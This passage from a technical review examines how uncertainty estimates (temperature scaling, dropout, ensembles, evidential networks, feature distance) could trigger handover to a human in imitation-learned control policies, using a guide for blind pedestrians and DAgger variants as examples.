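This example assumes that the guide is uncertain from the start. A confident error triggers no alarm when it happens. Uncertainty can rise only later, once the user has followed the wrong instruction somewhere unfamiliar, and with ordinary ReLU networks even that isn't guaranteed. If the first strange-looking image comes 0.6 seconds after the wrong instruction, too little of the time budget remains for the 0.8-second takeover.

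How much an alarm that responds to unfamiliarity can help depends on how long the machine spends in states that are unfamiliar but still recoverable. This could be many seconds on a wide square, but it may be a single step on a narrow pavement where the experts themselves walked close to the kerb. At the crossing, the view looks completely familiar until the car arrives, so the alarm can't help there, however good its estimates are.

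Executing eight actions between observations helped the imitators in the simulation, but if the uncertainty estimate is updated only at each observation, this can delay detection by several steps, which count against the budget. The fallback can also cause problems. Geiger and Straehle show that a safety layer added only after training can lead the policy into states from which it never learned to recover, so its imitation error may again grow quadratically. After a false alarm, for instance, the guide's user may be standing at an odd angle in the middle of the pavement, and the guide has to continue from there.

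### Why missed errors come in runs

The simplest estimate of the risk over a whole walk treats every step as an independent draw. With an error rate of 0.001 and 200 steps, the chance of at least one error is

1 − 0.999^200 ≈ 0.18

If an alarm catches 90 per cent of errors in time, the rate of missed errors is 0.0001 per step, and the chance of at least one missed error in 200 steps falls to about 2 per cent. But at five images a second, 200 steps last only 40 seconds. Over an hour, which has 18,000 steps, the chance is about 83 per cent.

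The steps are not independent, though. Two images taken a fifth of a second apart are nearly the same, so a network that gets one wrong will probably get the next one wrong, with similar confidence. Mario in front of his obstacle is an extreme case, in which a controller kept receiving much the same input and giving the same wrong answer.

If the guide's errors come in runs of 20, with the same average rate of 0.001 per step, only about 1 per cent of walks contain any error, compared with 18 per cent when errors are independent. Assuming independence therefore overstates the risk if a single wrong instruction is enough to cause harm. But an isolated wrong instruction lasts a fifth of a second, and the next one corrects it before the user has moved far. A run of 20 lasts four seconds, in which the user walks 5.6 metres.

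Treating errors as independent greatly underestimates the risk of harm that takes several wrong instructions in a row. If it takes five, the chance of harm in a 200-step walk is about 2 in 10 trillion when errors are independent, but about 1 in 100 when they come in runs of 20.

The same applies to the alarm. If it caught each wrong image with an independent probability of 0.9, it would almost never miss five in a row, let alone 20. But suppose it catches every wrong image in nine runs out of ten and none in the other, perhaps because the features of a manhole look like those of asphalt from every angle. It still catches 90 per cent of wrong images on average, and a test on shuffled images would give the same score. In use, about one walk in 1,000 would contain four seconds of wrong instructions without any warning. Requiring several uncertain images before an alarm, or averaging over them,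 doesn't help in these runs, because the alarm misjudges every image in the same way.

A developer should therefore count runs of errors, or whole walks, rather than individual images. The useful figures are how often a run begins, how long it lasts, and how often the alarm comes within the time budget.

### Why average calibration does not limit harm

Suppose the guide has a confidence of 0.99 on each of 100,000 test steps and is wrong on 1,000 of them. Suppose also that 1,000 of the steps are at places such as kerbs, where a wrong instruction leads into an unrecoverable state. If the errors are spread evenly, 10 of them happen at these places. If the errors are all concentrated there, the guide is wrong on every one of these steps. The expected calibration error is zero in both cases, because the guide's confidence matches its overall accuracy of 99%.

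The quantity that matters for safety is the joint rate of being wrong, confident and in danger, which is the product of three factors:

P(wrong, confident, danger) = P(danger) × P(confident | danger) × P(wrong | confident, danger)

In the example, the last factor is 0.01 in one case and 1 in the other. Calibration determines only the average of this factor over all states with the same confidence, and most of those states are harmless stretches of pavement.

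A calibrated guide with a confidence of 0.99 can't be wrong on more than 1 per cent of steps. But over a 200-step walk, that limit still allows two errors on average, and calibration doesn't prevent both from happening at a kerb. If calibration was tested on walks by experts, the limit also doesn't apply to the states that the guide's own mistakes lead to.

Measuring the error rate at dangerous places directly would be better, but it takes a lot of data. If a tester sees no errors in n independent trials, the true rate is below about 3/n with 95 per cent confidence. Showing that the guide is confidently wrong at fewer than one kerb in 1,000 therefore takes about 3,000 approaches without such an error. Thirty images of the same approach count as roughly one trial. The approaches also have to include the crooked ones that the guide itself causes.

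## Uncertainty estimates tested on fixed data

The easiest way to test an uncertainty estimate is to run it on recorded examples with known labels. This puts nobody at risk, and researchers can compare many methods on the same images. Some tests blur or darken the images and measure whether confidence still matches accuracy. Others add images that belong to none of the classes and check whether uncertainty is higher on them. Nearly all of this evidence comes from photographs, road signs or tables of data, and very little comes from control tasks.

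### Rescaling the scores

The simplest remedy leaves the trained network alone and corrects its confidence afterwards. Platt scaling does this for a classifier with two classes. It takes the network's score z and computes

q = 1 / (1 + e^−(az + b))

The developer picks a and b to minimise the usual penalty on validation data, which are examples kept out of training. Temperature scaling works for any number of classes and has a single adjustable number, the temperature T:

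q(k) = exp(z_k / T) / Σ exp(z_j / T)

A temperature above 1 narrows the gaps between the scores. At T = 2, the scores of 4, 2 and 0 that gave the guide a confidence of 0.87 become 2, 1 and 0, and the confidence falls to 0.67. The same score is still the highest, so the guide gives the same instruction.

Guo and colleagues tried temperature scaling on 19 combinations of network and dataset, and it lowered the expected calibration error in 18 of them. The exception was a set of news articles on which the error was already below 1 per cent. The error fell from 16.5 to 1.3 per cent for a 110-layer network on photographs in 100 categories, and from 5.5 to 1.9 per cent for a 152-layer network on ImageNet, which has photographs in 1,000 categories. Finding T takes a fraction of a second, and using it takes one division per score. More flexible corrections were often worse. Matrix scaling, which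 fits a matrix of numbers, overfitted the validation data and raised the 110-layer network's error to 25.5 per cent.

A single temperature can't correct every group of predictions, though. Of the guide's earlier 200 predictions, 100 had a confidence of 0.95, and 80 of those were right. The other 100 had a confidence of 0.60, and 58 were right. Suppose for simplicity that the guide had only two options. A temperature of 2.12 then lowers 0.95 to 0.80, which matches the first group's accuracy, but it also lowers 0.60 to 0.55, which is slightly further from the second group's accuracy of 0.58. The expected calibration error still falls from 0.085 to about 0.016.

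Temperature scaling improves an alarm very little. With two options, it keeps all predictions in the same order of confidence, so any threshold on the new values stops the same walks as some threshold on the old ones. *Don't Collapse Your Features* (2026) describes the ranking as unchanged in general, but it can change with three or more classes. Suppose that on one image the logit for "left" is 1 above that for "straight" and far above that for "right", while on another image it is 1.8 above both. The confidences are 0.73 and 0.75, but at T = 2 they become 0.62 and 0.55, which reverses their order. The way T is chosen does not ensure that such swaps favour the correct predictions.

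The other weakness is the validation data, which Guo and colleagues assume come from the same distribution as the test data. A temperature fitted to data from dry summer pavement stays the same in snow, however often the classifier is wrong there.

### Averaging several networks

Monte Carlo dropout obtains many different predictions from one network. During training, dropout switches off a random share of the network's units at each step, so that no single unit becomes indispensable. Engineers normally turn it off afterwards. Gal and Ghahramani proposed in 2016 to leave it on in use, run the same image through the network M times with different units switched off, and average the results:

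p̄(k) = (1/M) Σ p_m(k)

Here p_m(k) is the probability of option k in run m. They interpret the average as an approximation to the Bayesian one.

How much the runs differ depends partly on the dropout rate and the size of the network, and neither has anything to do with how familiar the image is. Suppose the margin between two scores is the sum of equal contributions from n units, and dropout removes each unit with probability r and scales up the others to compensate. The spread of the margin, relative to its average, is then

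√[ r / ((1 − r) n) ]

With 1,000 units and a dropout rate of 0.1, the margin varies by about 1 per cent between runs. A margin of 10 in favour of a wrong instruction would therefore vary by only about 0.1, and nearly every run would give a confidence above 0.9999. In a real network the runs can differ more, because the units contribute unequally and several layers may use dropout. But if many units contribute to a wrong answer, the network will usually still give that answer when dropout removes a few of them.

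A deep ensemble uses the same average over separately trained networks. The networks share a design and training data, but they start from different random weights and usually process the data in different orders. They tend to agree where the data determine the answer and can differ elsewhere. The developer has to train and store M networks and run all of them on every image.

An ensemble takes less compute to train if its members are separate last layers on top of one fixed network. *Beyond Accuracy* (2026) builds such ensembles, with five last layers, for large pretrained models of geospatial data. They have the same drawback as the last-layer Bayesian methods, because all five layers receive the same features and so can all misclassify a manhole as asphalt.

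### Ambiguity and disagreement

Averaging hides whether the individual predictions agreed. The entropy split from the first section recovers this. In bits, the entropy of a prediction is

H(p) = −Σ p(k) log₂ p(k)

and the entropy of the average prediction is

H(p̄) = (1/M) Σ H(p_m) + D

The first term on the right-hand side is the aleatoric part, and the disagreement, D, is the epistemic part. The table applies the formula to four models that choose between left and right.

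| Predictions (left, right) | Total entropy | Average individual entropy | Disagreement D |
|---|---|---|---|
| All four (0.5, 0.5) | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| Two (1, 0) and two (0, 1) | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| Three (0.99, 0.01) and one (0.01, 0.99) | 0.82 | 0.08 | 0.74 |
| All four (0.99, 0.01) | 0.08 | 0.08 | 0 |

The first row could describe the bollard, where either instruction is safe. The second row has equally high total entropy, but the models' predictions conflict, so the guide should hand over control. In the third row, only one of the four models predicts differently from the rest, and that is enough to produce a large disagreement.

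The last row is dangerous if the correct answer is "right", because all four models are then wrong even though every column is close to zero. The row would look the same if all four were correct, so no threshold on these quantities can distinguish the two cases. Other measures of disagreement have the same problem. For example, *Don't Collapse Your Features* sums the variance of each class's probability across the ensemble, which is also zero when the members agree.

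How often all four networks are wrong together depends on whether their errors have a common cause. Suppose each is wrong on 1 image in 100. If their errors were independent, all four would be wrong on 1 image in 100 million. But if half of each network's errors come from a gap in the training walks that affects all of them, they are wrong together on at least 1 image in 200. Adding networks reduces only the errors they don't share, so it doesn't help at the crossing, where every network learns to answer "go straight".

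### Evidential networks

An evidential network tries to estimate both kinds of uncertainty in a single run. The best-known version comes from Sensoy and colleagues (2018). For each of the K options, the network outputs an amount of evidence e_k, which is zero or more, and then

α_k = e_k + 1,  S = Σ α_k,  p(k) = α_k / S,  u = K / S

The numbers α_k define a Dirichlet distribution, which is a distribution over possible lists of probabilities. The larger their sum S, the more tightly the distribution concentrates around its average p, and the lower the epistemic uncertainty u. If the guide outputs no evidence, each option has a probability of 1/3 and u is 1. If it outputs 9 units for each option, the probabilities are still 1/3, but u is only 0.1. This would indicate good evidence that experts choose all three options equally often.

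Training such a network is harder than it looks, because the recordings contain only actions and never the amount of evidence that a well-informed learner should report. Bengs, Hüllermeier and Waegeman (2022), in *Pitfalls of Epistemic Uncertainty Quantification through Loss Minimisation*, argue that minimising a penalty on such data gives the network no incentive to report its epistemic uncertainty faithfully. Their simplest case is a coin. Let θ be the unknown probability of heads, and let the network report a distribution for θ with mean θ̄ and variance V. If y is 1 for heads and 0 for tails, the expected squared error on one toss is

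E[(θ − y)²] = (θ̄ − y)² + V

Any reported variance therefore adds to the penalty. For a Dirichlet distribution with two options, V = θ̄(1 − θ̄)/(S + 1). After 6 heads in 10 tosses, with θ̄ = 0.6, raising S from 10 to 1,000 cuts V from 0.022 to 0.0002 without changing the prediction. Training keeps increasing S, so the network's reported variance for θ shrinks towards zero whether it has been trained on ten tosses or ten million. Bengs and colleagues derive the same tendency for every convex penalty.

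In practice, developers add a second penalty that pulls the output towards a uniform Dirichlet distribution, which represents no evidence. *Epistemic Deep Learning* (2022) describes the method of Sensoy and colleagues in these terms. Bengs and colleagues acknowledge that a pull towards a prior distribution can turn the minimisation into proper Bayesian inference, but the strength of the pull then matters a great deal. Suppose we use the logarithmic penalty, average it over N tosses, and give the pull a weight of λ. The minimum is at

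α_k = 1 + (share of tosses with result k) / λ

The total evidence is therefore 1/λ, whatever N is. With λ = 0.1, the network outputs 10 units of evidence after 10 tosses and also after 10,000. Matching the Bayesian answer requires λ = 1/N. For the guide, N would be roughly the number of training images that resemble the current one, which is what its evidence was supposed to measure.

*Is Epistemic Uncertainty Faithfully Represented by Evidential Deep Learning Methods?* (2024) notes that many authors claim state-of-the-art results for evidential networks, for instance in detecting unfamiliar inputs. Shen, Ryu and colleagues (2024), in *Are Uncertainty Quantification Capabilities of Evidential Deep Learning a Mirage?*, accept that the methods can be effective on such tasks but conclude that they are so despite poor uncertainty estimates. Poor estimates matter less for an alarm, which only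 needs a score that is higher before failures than before successes. But a score that meets only this requirement does not show how likely a failure is. The developer therefore has to set the handover threshold from observed failures, and there is little reason to expect that threshold to hold in new surroundings.

Others have tried to repair the method:

- Shen and colleagues suggest adding uncertainty about the network's own weights, which takes more computation and so gives up some of the method's main advantage.
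- Carlotti, Gligić and Farahi (2026), in *Density-Informed Pseudo-Counts for Calibrated Evidential Deep Learning*, agree that the standard method mixes up the two kinds of uncertainty and is systematically overconfident on unfamiliar inputs. They estimate separately how common inputs like the current one are in the training data, and shrink the prediction towards equal probabilities where such inputs are rare. They report better calibration under distribution shift.
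- *Variational Inference for Evidential Deep Learning* (2026) derives the penalty from Bayesian inference and puts a strict upper limit on the evidence that the network can report.

The density repair looks the most promising because it supplies the missing information about N, but it depends on how accurate the density estimate is. Limiting the evidence prevents runaway certainty but does not ensure that the reported amount is right. Bengs and colleagues also argue more generally that epistemic uncertainty has no true value to check an estimate against, and that most methods have settings that directly change how much of it they report. These settings include the dropout rate and the prior in a Bayesian network.

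### Distance from the training data

It is also possible to ignore the predicted probabilities and measure how far an image is from the training images. Pixels are a poor basis for this, since moving the camera slightly changes almost all of them, so most methods use the features that the network computes before its last layer. A common choice is the Mahalanobis distance:

1. Run all the training images through the network and record their features φ.
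2. Compute the average feature vector μ_k for each class and a shared covariance matrix Σ, which describes how the features vary around these averages.
3. For a new image, compute the distance to the nearest class average:

d² = min over k of (φ − μ_k)ᵀ Σ⁻¹ (φ − μ_k)

The matrix makes the distance depend on how much each feature normally varies. Suppose two unrelated features have standard deviations of 1 and 0.1, and a new image differs from the class average by 0.5 in both. The first feature adds 0.25 to d² and the second adds 25, because a difference of 0.5 is ordinary for the first and very unusual for the second.

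This alarm responds to unfamiliarity, whether or not the instruction is wrong. Fresh snow on a wide, empty path may trigger it even though "go straight" is correct. It stays silent at the crossing because the view is familiar. If the manhole and the asphalt have nearly the same features, they are at nearly the same distance. *Don't Collapse Your Features* reports that center loss, a training penalty that pulls each class's features together, makes unfamiliar images harder to detect, plausibly because a network that learns to ignore differences within a class may also discard the ones that would reveal a new object.

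The five methods place very different demands on a small computer. Suppose the guide needs 20 milliseconds to run its network once and receives a new image every 200 milliseconds.

| Method | Runs per image | Time per image | Networks stored |
|---|---|---|---|
| Temperature scaling | 1 | 20 ms | 1 |
| Evidential network | 1 | 20 ms | 1 |
| Feature distance | 1 | slightly over 20 ms | 1, plus averages and covariance |
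| Ensemble of five | 5 | 100 ms | 5 |
| Dropout with ten runs | 10 | 200 ms | 1 |

Ten dropout runs would use up all the time between images unless the computer can do several at once. Some published results rely on far more runs. In *Can You Trust Your Model's Uncertainty?*, Ovadia, Nado and colleagues (2019) used 128 dropout runs per photograph, which would take the guide over two and a half seconds. However, they found that most of the benefit comes from the first five runs or networks.

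### Early tests on unfamiliar and degraded images

In an early robotics test, described in *Introspective Classification for Robot Perception*, Grimmett, Triebel and colleagues trained seven classifiers, none of them a deep network, to distinguish stop signs from signs that ban lorries. All seven classified 400 test images without error, so they could not be ranked by accuracy. The researchers then showed them five other kinds of sign and measured the entropy of their predictions on a scale from 0 to 1. Neither label was right for these signs, so the entropy should ideally have been close to 1.

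LogitBoost, which combines many simple decision rules, had an average entropy between 0.01 and 0.06, depending on the sign. An entropy of 0.02 corresponds to a confidence of about 99.8 per cent. Gaussian process classifiers, which average over many possible boundaries and become less certain far from the training examples, averaged between 0.54 and 0.93. The classifiers were most confident on a 70 km/h sign, which Grimmett and colleagues attribute to its resemblance to the lorry ban sign. They concede that nobody can guarantee a new kind of object will be far from the training data in the space where the classifier measures distance.

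They also used the probabilities to make decisions, with images of traffic lights, pedestrians and cars. If missing an object costs c times as much as stopping for nothing, a robot that minimises its expected cost should go only when

P(object) < 1 / (1 + c)

Grimmett and colleagues raised c as high as ten million. At that setting, one confident miss outweighs all the unnecessary stops together. They first concluded that classifiers which average over many boundaries would cause fewer catastrophic accidents, but a later correction weakened this conclusion considerably. The calibration step for the support vector machines, which use a single boundary, could not output any probability between about one in a million and 0.0025. Some cases that belonged in this gap were placed below it, so the classifier appeared far more certain than it should have. After the fault was fixed, the support vector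 machines made better decisions, and one of the Gaussian process classifiers turned out to make catastrophic ones too. Only the random forest avoided catastrophic decisions on all three datasets, but it did so by being uncertain about everything, so it was not useful.

Ovadia and colleagues ran the first large comparison of deep networks under increasing distribution shift. They distorted test photographs in 16 ways, such as blurring, each at five strengths. The networks had never trained on the distorted versions. The table gives the expected calibration error over all 80 combinations, for one set of photographs with 10 categories and another with 1,000. The upper quartile is the error that a quarter of the combinations reached or exceeded.

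| Method | 10 categories: median | 10 categories: upper quartile | 1,000 categories: median | 1,000 categories: upper quartile |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain network | 0.127 | 0.288 | 0.102 | 0.164 |
| Temperature scaling | 0.049 | 0.180 | 0.072 | 0.129 |
| Monte Carlo dropout | 0.034 | 0.174 | 0.043 | 0.109 |
| Ensemble of ten | 0.037 | 0.110 | 0.032 | 0.053 |
| Dropout in last layer only | 0.136 | 0.292 | 0.071 | 0.123 |

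Temperature scaling was well calibrated under mild distortion. On the 10-category photographs, the lower quartile of its calibration error (the average gap between confidence and accuracy) was 0.022, compared with 0.031 for the ensemble. Under stronger distortion, the ensemble was better calibrated. Networks with twice as many filters were no better calibrated than the originals, so the ensemble's advantage did not come simply from having more weights. Even so, the ensemble's calibration error on these photographs was at least 0.11 for a quarter of the distortions.

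The low-compute methods in the last row performed poorly. Restricting dropout to the last layer gave no improvement over the plain network on the 10-category photographs, and a Bayesian method limited to the last layer did little better. Kristiadi, Hein and Hennig proved that a Laplace approximation limits confidence far from the data. These results don't contradict that proof, because neither method is the approximation they studied. But a blurred photograph is not infinitely far from the training data, so a limit that applies at great distances may have little effect on it.

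Other data produced different rankings. On clicks on online advertisements, temperature scaling worsened calibration under shift, with a median error of 0.113 against 0.097 for the plain network, and dropout was best at 0.085. On handwritten digits, a Bayesian method that learns a distribution for every weight did best, but it was very hard to train on larger problems. Ovadia and colleagues warn that the ranking of methods on the digits is a poor guide to their ranking on other data.

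The most worrying result came from DNA sequences. The classifiers had learned to recognise 10 groups of bacteria, and the test included sequences from both these groups and 60 unknown ones. Ensembles again did best, but even they were right less than 65 per cent of the time when their confidence was at least 0.9. A guide that hands over only when confidence falls below 0.9 would act on all of these predictions, and more than a third would be wrong.

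### Which methods lead in 2026

Newer studies cover other data and methods that need less compute, but they rarely compare all five families under the same conditions. Any current ranking therefore relies on partial comparisons, and it also depends on what the estimate is used for.

Ensembles still have the best record for calibration under distribution shift, though versions that need fewer computing resources can now match them. *Evaluating Prediction Uncertainty Estimates from BatchEnsemble* (2026) tested a deep ensemble, Monte Carlo dropout and BatchEnsemble on tabular data. BatchEnsemble's members share most of their weights and differ only in small sets of multipliers. On a shifted version of the Adult dataset, BatchEnsemble was best on all the uncertainty measures, followed by the deep ensemble and then dropout. On the Phoneme dataset, all the methods tied on the original data, but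 the two kinds of ensemble did best under shift.

The size of the epistemic uncertainty estimates didn't follow this order. Under shift, the deep ensemble gave the highest estimates on Adult and BatchEnsemble by far the lowest. BatchEnsemble gave the highest on a breast-cancer dataset, and dropout did on Phoneme. A developer who switches methods therefore has to set the handover threshold again, and can't assume that a higher uncertainty estimate is a better one.

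Object detectors, which locate and classify the objects in an image, often become less certain on unusual images, but not by enough to match their loss of accuracy. *Monte Carlo Stochastic Depth for Uncertainty Estimation in Deep Learning* (2026) tested several detectors on six kinds of unusual image. On pictures of tattoos, one of the hardest kinds, the standard accuracy measure fell by about 76 per cent for the detector Faster R-CNN, and its entropy rose from 0.80 to 1.57. Some other detectors also became less certain as their accuracy fell, but they remained overconfident. An uncertainty threshold that works for one detector could therefore miss most failures of another. The paper's method, which randomly skips whole blocks of layers, performed about as well under shift as Monte Carlo dropout, which skips single units.

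Feature distance is a strong candidate for recognising unfamiliar images. *Don't Collapse Your Features* reports that a version of the Mahalanobis distance that combines several scales outperformed the alternatives, including an ensemble of five networks and temperature scaling. However, the networks had only 18 layers, and one comparison of this size can't establish whether the result holds for large robot policies.

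As the first section noted, the two kinds of uncertainty are hard to separate in practice. *VOLTA* (2026) cites a 2022 comparison by Valdenegro-Toro and Mori, who found that ensembles separated them better than dropout and two related methods. But Mucsányi, Kirchhof and Oh tested a wide range of Bayesian, evidential and distance-like methods on ImageNet in *Benchmarking Uncertainty Disentanglement* (2024), and none gave two estimates that each tracked only one kind. They also found that the methods had little room left to improve at predicting errors in general, while more specialised tasks remained harder. A developer should therefore choose an estimate by testing it on the intended task, not by whether it is labelled "epistemic".

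For the guide, these results favour a small ensemble, perhaps with shared weights, and a second alarm based on an image's distance from the training data in feature space. The two would partly complement each other, since networks can agree on an image far from the training data. Neither would help when the networks make the same error on an image that resembles the training data.

### Why a good test score may not carry over to control

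The images in a fixed test set don't depend on what the policy does. Suppose the guide answers "veer left", towards the road, for a recorded image where the walker went straight. This counts as one error in the test, and the next image still shows the middle of the pavement, because the walker recorded it from there. If someone were following the guide, the next image would show the kerb.

Two guides can therefore have identical test scores and very different accident rates. Suppose both give the same wrong instructions on the same 10 of 1,000 test images, with the same uncertainty. When the user then drifts towards the kerb, one guide outputs "veer right" and the other outputs "go straight" with a confidence of 0.99. The test set contains no images from that position, so the scores don't reflect this difference.

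Adding blur or noise to images doesn't fill this gap, because it changes their quality but leaves the camera where the expert carried it. The right answer also usually stays visible. *Explicit Abstention Knobs for Predictable Reliability in Video Question Answering* (2026) points out that standard studies of distribution shift change the inputs but keep the link between input and answer valid, and contrasts them with inputs that contain less information about the answer. The guide's crossing is an example of the second kind, because even a sharp image there lacks information needed for the answer.

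Developers could record additional test images from bad positions, much as the makers of the forest-trail drone did. For example, someone could carry the guide's camera along the edge of the kerb and label each image with the way back. This would be worth doing because it would show whether uncertainty rises there, but it wouldn't show how often the guide leads its user to the kerb, or at what angle and speed.

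The timing of an alarm is even harder to test on recorded data. The time budget starts with the wrong action, which never happens in a recording. The guide's uncertainty half a second later is measured on a path that its user would already have left. A recording also can't show what happens after the alarm. If the guide tells its user to stop, the user may turn round, step sideways or wait for help, and the next image depends on which they do.

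Diaz Cabrera argues that a guide for blind pedestrians must perform consistently in familiar environments and react safely to the unknown. Fixed data can test much of the first requirement but only a small part of the second, because the recording doesn't include the consequences of a reaction. The same limit applies to testing DropoutDAgger and EnsembleDAgger. They use variation in predictions between runs or networks to decide whether the learner or the expert acts, and each decision changes what the camera records next.

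## Simulated tasks in which uncertainty decides who is in control

In a simulator, unlike in a recording, each image depends on what the policy and the expert have just done. Researchers can also switch control between the two thousands of times without endangering anyone.

Most methods in this section are variants of DAgger, which trains a policy on the actions an expert would take in states the policy itself has reached. Plain DAgger uses a weighted coin toss to decide whether the expert or the policy acts at each step, so the policy can get control however bad its next action is. The variants replace the coin toss with a rule that usually depends on an uncertainty estimate.

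### The decision rules

Handing over control when confidence is low is an idea slightly older than DAgger. Diaz Cabrera traces it to Confident Execution, a method by Chernova and Veloso in which a classifier chooses the action and a teacher takes control when the classifier's confidence falls below a threshold. A single threshold worked for their first, simple classifier but not for more complex ones, because the boundaries between classes move during training and some classes are harder to separate than others. If the guide had seen few right turns, for example, it might be wrong one time in 50 when it chooses left with a confidence of 0.8, but one time in four when it chooses right with the same confidence. A threshold of 0.75 would allow the wrong right turns, and one of 0.9 would interrupt many correct left turns. Chernova and Veloso therefore gave each boundary its own threshold.

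Their later method, Confidence-Based Autonomy, also lets the teacher correct the machine at any time and adds each correction to the training data. The teacher can therefore correct confident errors, which never trigger a request for help, but only after noticing them.

SafeDAgger, by Zhang and Cho, trains a second classifier to predict whether the policy's action will be close to the expert's, and lets the policy act only if the prediction is yes. But this safety classifier also learns from a finite dataset, so it can be overconfident for the same reasons as the policy. On an image unlike any in training, the policy may wrongly choose "go straight" and the safety classifier may wrongly predict "safe", both with near-certainty.

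Menda, Driggs-Campbell and Kochenderfer (2017), in *DropoutDAgger*, dispense with the second classifier. They run the policy N times with dropout switched on and compare each resulting action a_j with the expert's. The policy gets control if

(1/N) × (number of runs with ‖a_j − a_expert‖ ≤ τ) ≥ p

The machine then carries out the average of the N actions. Suppose the expert would steer 4 degrees to the right, τ is 2 degrees and p is 0.6. If seven of ten runs give angles between 2 and 6 degrees, the policy acts. If the runs are scattered between −10 and 18 degrees and only two are in that range, the expert acts, even if the average is exactly 4 degrees. A rule that compared only the average with the expert's action would let the policy act in both cases.

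This rule catches confident errors, because when ten runs produce the same wrong action, all ten are far from the expert's. But the rule requires knowing what the expert would do at every step. Once the guide is in use, the expert's action isn't available, so an alarm can rely only on the scatter of the runs, and a confident error produces very little scatter. Good results with DropoutDAgger therefore show that training was safe, but they are much weaker evidence that such an alarm would work afterwards.

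The same three researchers replaced dropout with an ensemble in *EnsembleDAgger* (2018). Their policy must meet two conditions before it can act:

‖ā − a_expert‖² ≤ τ  and  σ² ≤ χ

Here ā is the average of the networks' actions and σ² is their variance. The quantity in the first condition is called the discrepancy, and the quantity in the second is called the doubt. The second condition assumes that experts usually stay away from danger, so unfamiliar states are more likely to be dangerous. In those states, even a small deviation from the expert's action could be unsafe.

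Menda and colleagues acknowledge that this treats familiarity as safety and fails where an expert must regularly pass close to danger. The guide has to do so at every kerb and crossing. Menda and colleagues also assume that the expert mostly has one preferred action. If the policy would pass the bollard on the right and the expert would pass it on the left, the discrepancy is large even though both ways are safe.

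In *HG-DAgger* (Human-Gated DAgger; Kelly, Sidrane and colleagues, 2018), a human rather than an uncertainty estimate decides who acts. The human watches, takes over when the situation looks unsafe and decides when to give control back. Only the human's actions during these recoveries go into the training data. Kelly and colleagues argue that rapid switching harms the data because people steer badly when the machine ignores some of their inputs. This can feel like a delay in the controls, and they may overcorrect.

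| Method | The learned policy acts when | Needs the expert's action to decide |
|---|---|---|
| Plain DAgger | a weighted coin toss selects it | No |
| Confidence-Based Autonomy | its confidence is high enough and the teacher doesn't intervene | No |
| SafeDAgger | a second classifier predicts a small error | No |
| DropoutDAgger | enough dropout runs are close to the expert's action | Yes |
| EnsembleDAgger | the networks agree and their average is close to the expert's action | Yes |
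| HG-DAgger | the human has not taken over | No, but a human must watch |

### Results with simulated experts

Menda and colleagues tested both of their methods on HalfCheetah, a simulated two-legged runner that earns reward for the distance it covers. The expert was another program that had learned to run by trial and error. They measured safety by the average reward that the policy and the expert earned together during training. This measure is indirect, since the average can be high despite a few bad falls.

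DropoutDAgger reports results averaged over 50 episodes. The combined system did as well as the expert alone, while plain DAgger and the rule behind SafeDAgger both lost reward. The paper tested that rule directly with the expert's true action, not with the classifier that SafeDAgger would use to predict it. Adding noise to the policy's observations made the other methods less safe, but not DropoutDAgger.

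In a second task, a simulated car had to leave a 100-metre-wide room through a 20-metre exit. The expert knew the car's exact position, but the policy had only 100 noisy distance measurements. DropoutDAgger again learned well without losing safety. However, a smaller τ or a larger p kept the expert in control so much of the time that the policy learned no better than with behavioural cloning.

Menda and colleagues first tested EnsembleDAgger on a pendulum that a controller has to bring to rest. The pendulum's state is just an angle and a speed, so they could map every state in which a rule would let the policy act. They compared the conditions individually. The doubt condition let the policy act near states that the expert had already labelled. The discrepancy condition also let it act in scattered, often dangerous regions where the policy's output was close to the expert's by chance.

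They then fixed the thresholds in advance and ran six rounds of training, repeating the experiment 30 times. With the doubt condition, the pendulum never left the region from which the expert could recover, but with the discrepancy condition it sometimes did, at both thresholds they tried. The stricter threshold reduced failures but slowed learning.

On HalfCheetah, with an ensemble of five networks and seven rounds of training, the doubt condition also gave a better policy for the same loss of combined reward. Using both conditions together was always safer than using either alone, but it improved the final policy only slightly and at some settings. This is decent evidence that networks disagree more on unfamiliar inputs in tasks with at most a few dozen measurements. Neither task involved camera images, where an unfamiliar object can have the same features as a familiar one.

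Menda and colleagues gave no method for choosing the thresholds. HG-DAgger records the ensemble's uncertainty each time the human takes over, and sets the threshold to the average over the last quarter of these takeovers, because the later ones involve policies closer to the final one. Kelly and colleagues contrast this with Confidence-Based Autonomy, which they describe as setting its threshold at three times the average distance between neighbouring training examples.

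The task was to weave between stationary cars, placed about every 30 metres on a two-lane road. Each policy started with 10,000 labels and received up to 2,000 more in each of five further rounds. In simulation, HG-DAgger learned faster and more steadily than plain DAgger or behavioural cloning. The final policy then started from comparable positions on both sides of the learned threshold.

| Doubt at the start | Collisions per km | Road departures per km | Average length of a departure |
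|---|---|---|---|
| Below the threshold | 0.6 | 0.6 | 1.6 seconds |
| Above the threshold | 7.5 | 12.1 | 3.7 seconds |

The threshold clearly separates safer starts from riskier ones, but the policy still collided about once every 1.6 kilometres from starts classed as safe. Kelly and colleagues used the threshold only to assess the policy and left automatic switching to future work.

An alarm threshold set to the average doubt at takeover would miss some of the situations in which a human felt the need to intervene, because some doubts fall below their average unless all are equal. If the doubts at the last four takeovers were 0.1, 0.2, 0.3 and 1.0, the threshold would be 0.4, and the alarm would have missed three of the four. A developer who wanted to catch nearly all such situations would have to use a low percentile instead and accept more false alarms.

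Kelly and colleagues also tested the policies in a real car, with simulated obstacles and a safety driver on board. Behavioural cloning had one collision and six road departures, plain DAgger had one collision and one road departure, and HG-DAgger had neither. The reported rates imply that behavioural cloning and plain DAgger each drove only about a kilometre. If HG-DAgger drove as far, its lack of collisions is compatible with a true rate of up to three per kilometre. The researchers warn against reading much into these figures.

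### UPMS: mixing two uncertainties

Diaz Cabrera objects that DropoutDAgger considers only the learner's uncertainty, so the expert has no chance to intervene if the learner is overconfident. The thesis proposes Uncertainty-Aware Policy Mixing and Sampling (UPMS), which weighs the uncertainties of the learner and the expert and gives more control to the more certain one.

The learner's uncertainty is the variance σ² of its output over 16 dropout runs. The experiment turns it into a weight with

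α = 1 − tanh(30σ²)

where tanh is a function that rises from 0 towards 1. With zero variance the weight is 1, at a variance of 0.01 it is 0.71, and at 0.1 it is only 0.005. For the human, the thesis uses a much cruder measure. The human's uncertainty is zero while they are steering and infinite while they aren't. The requirements that Diaz Cabrera sets for the mixture then lead to four cases.

| Human | Learner | Who gets control |
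|---|---|---|
| Steering | Uncertain | The human |
| Not steering | Certain | The learner |
| Steering | Certain | Each gets half |
| Not steering | Uncertain | Undefined; the designer must decide |

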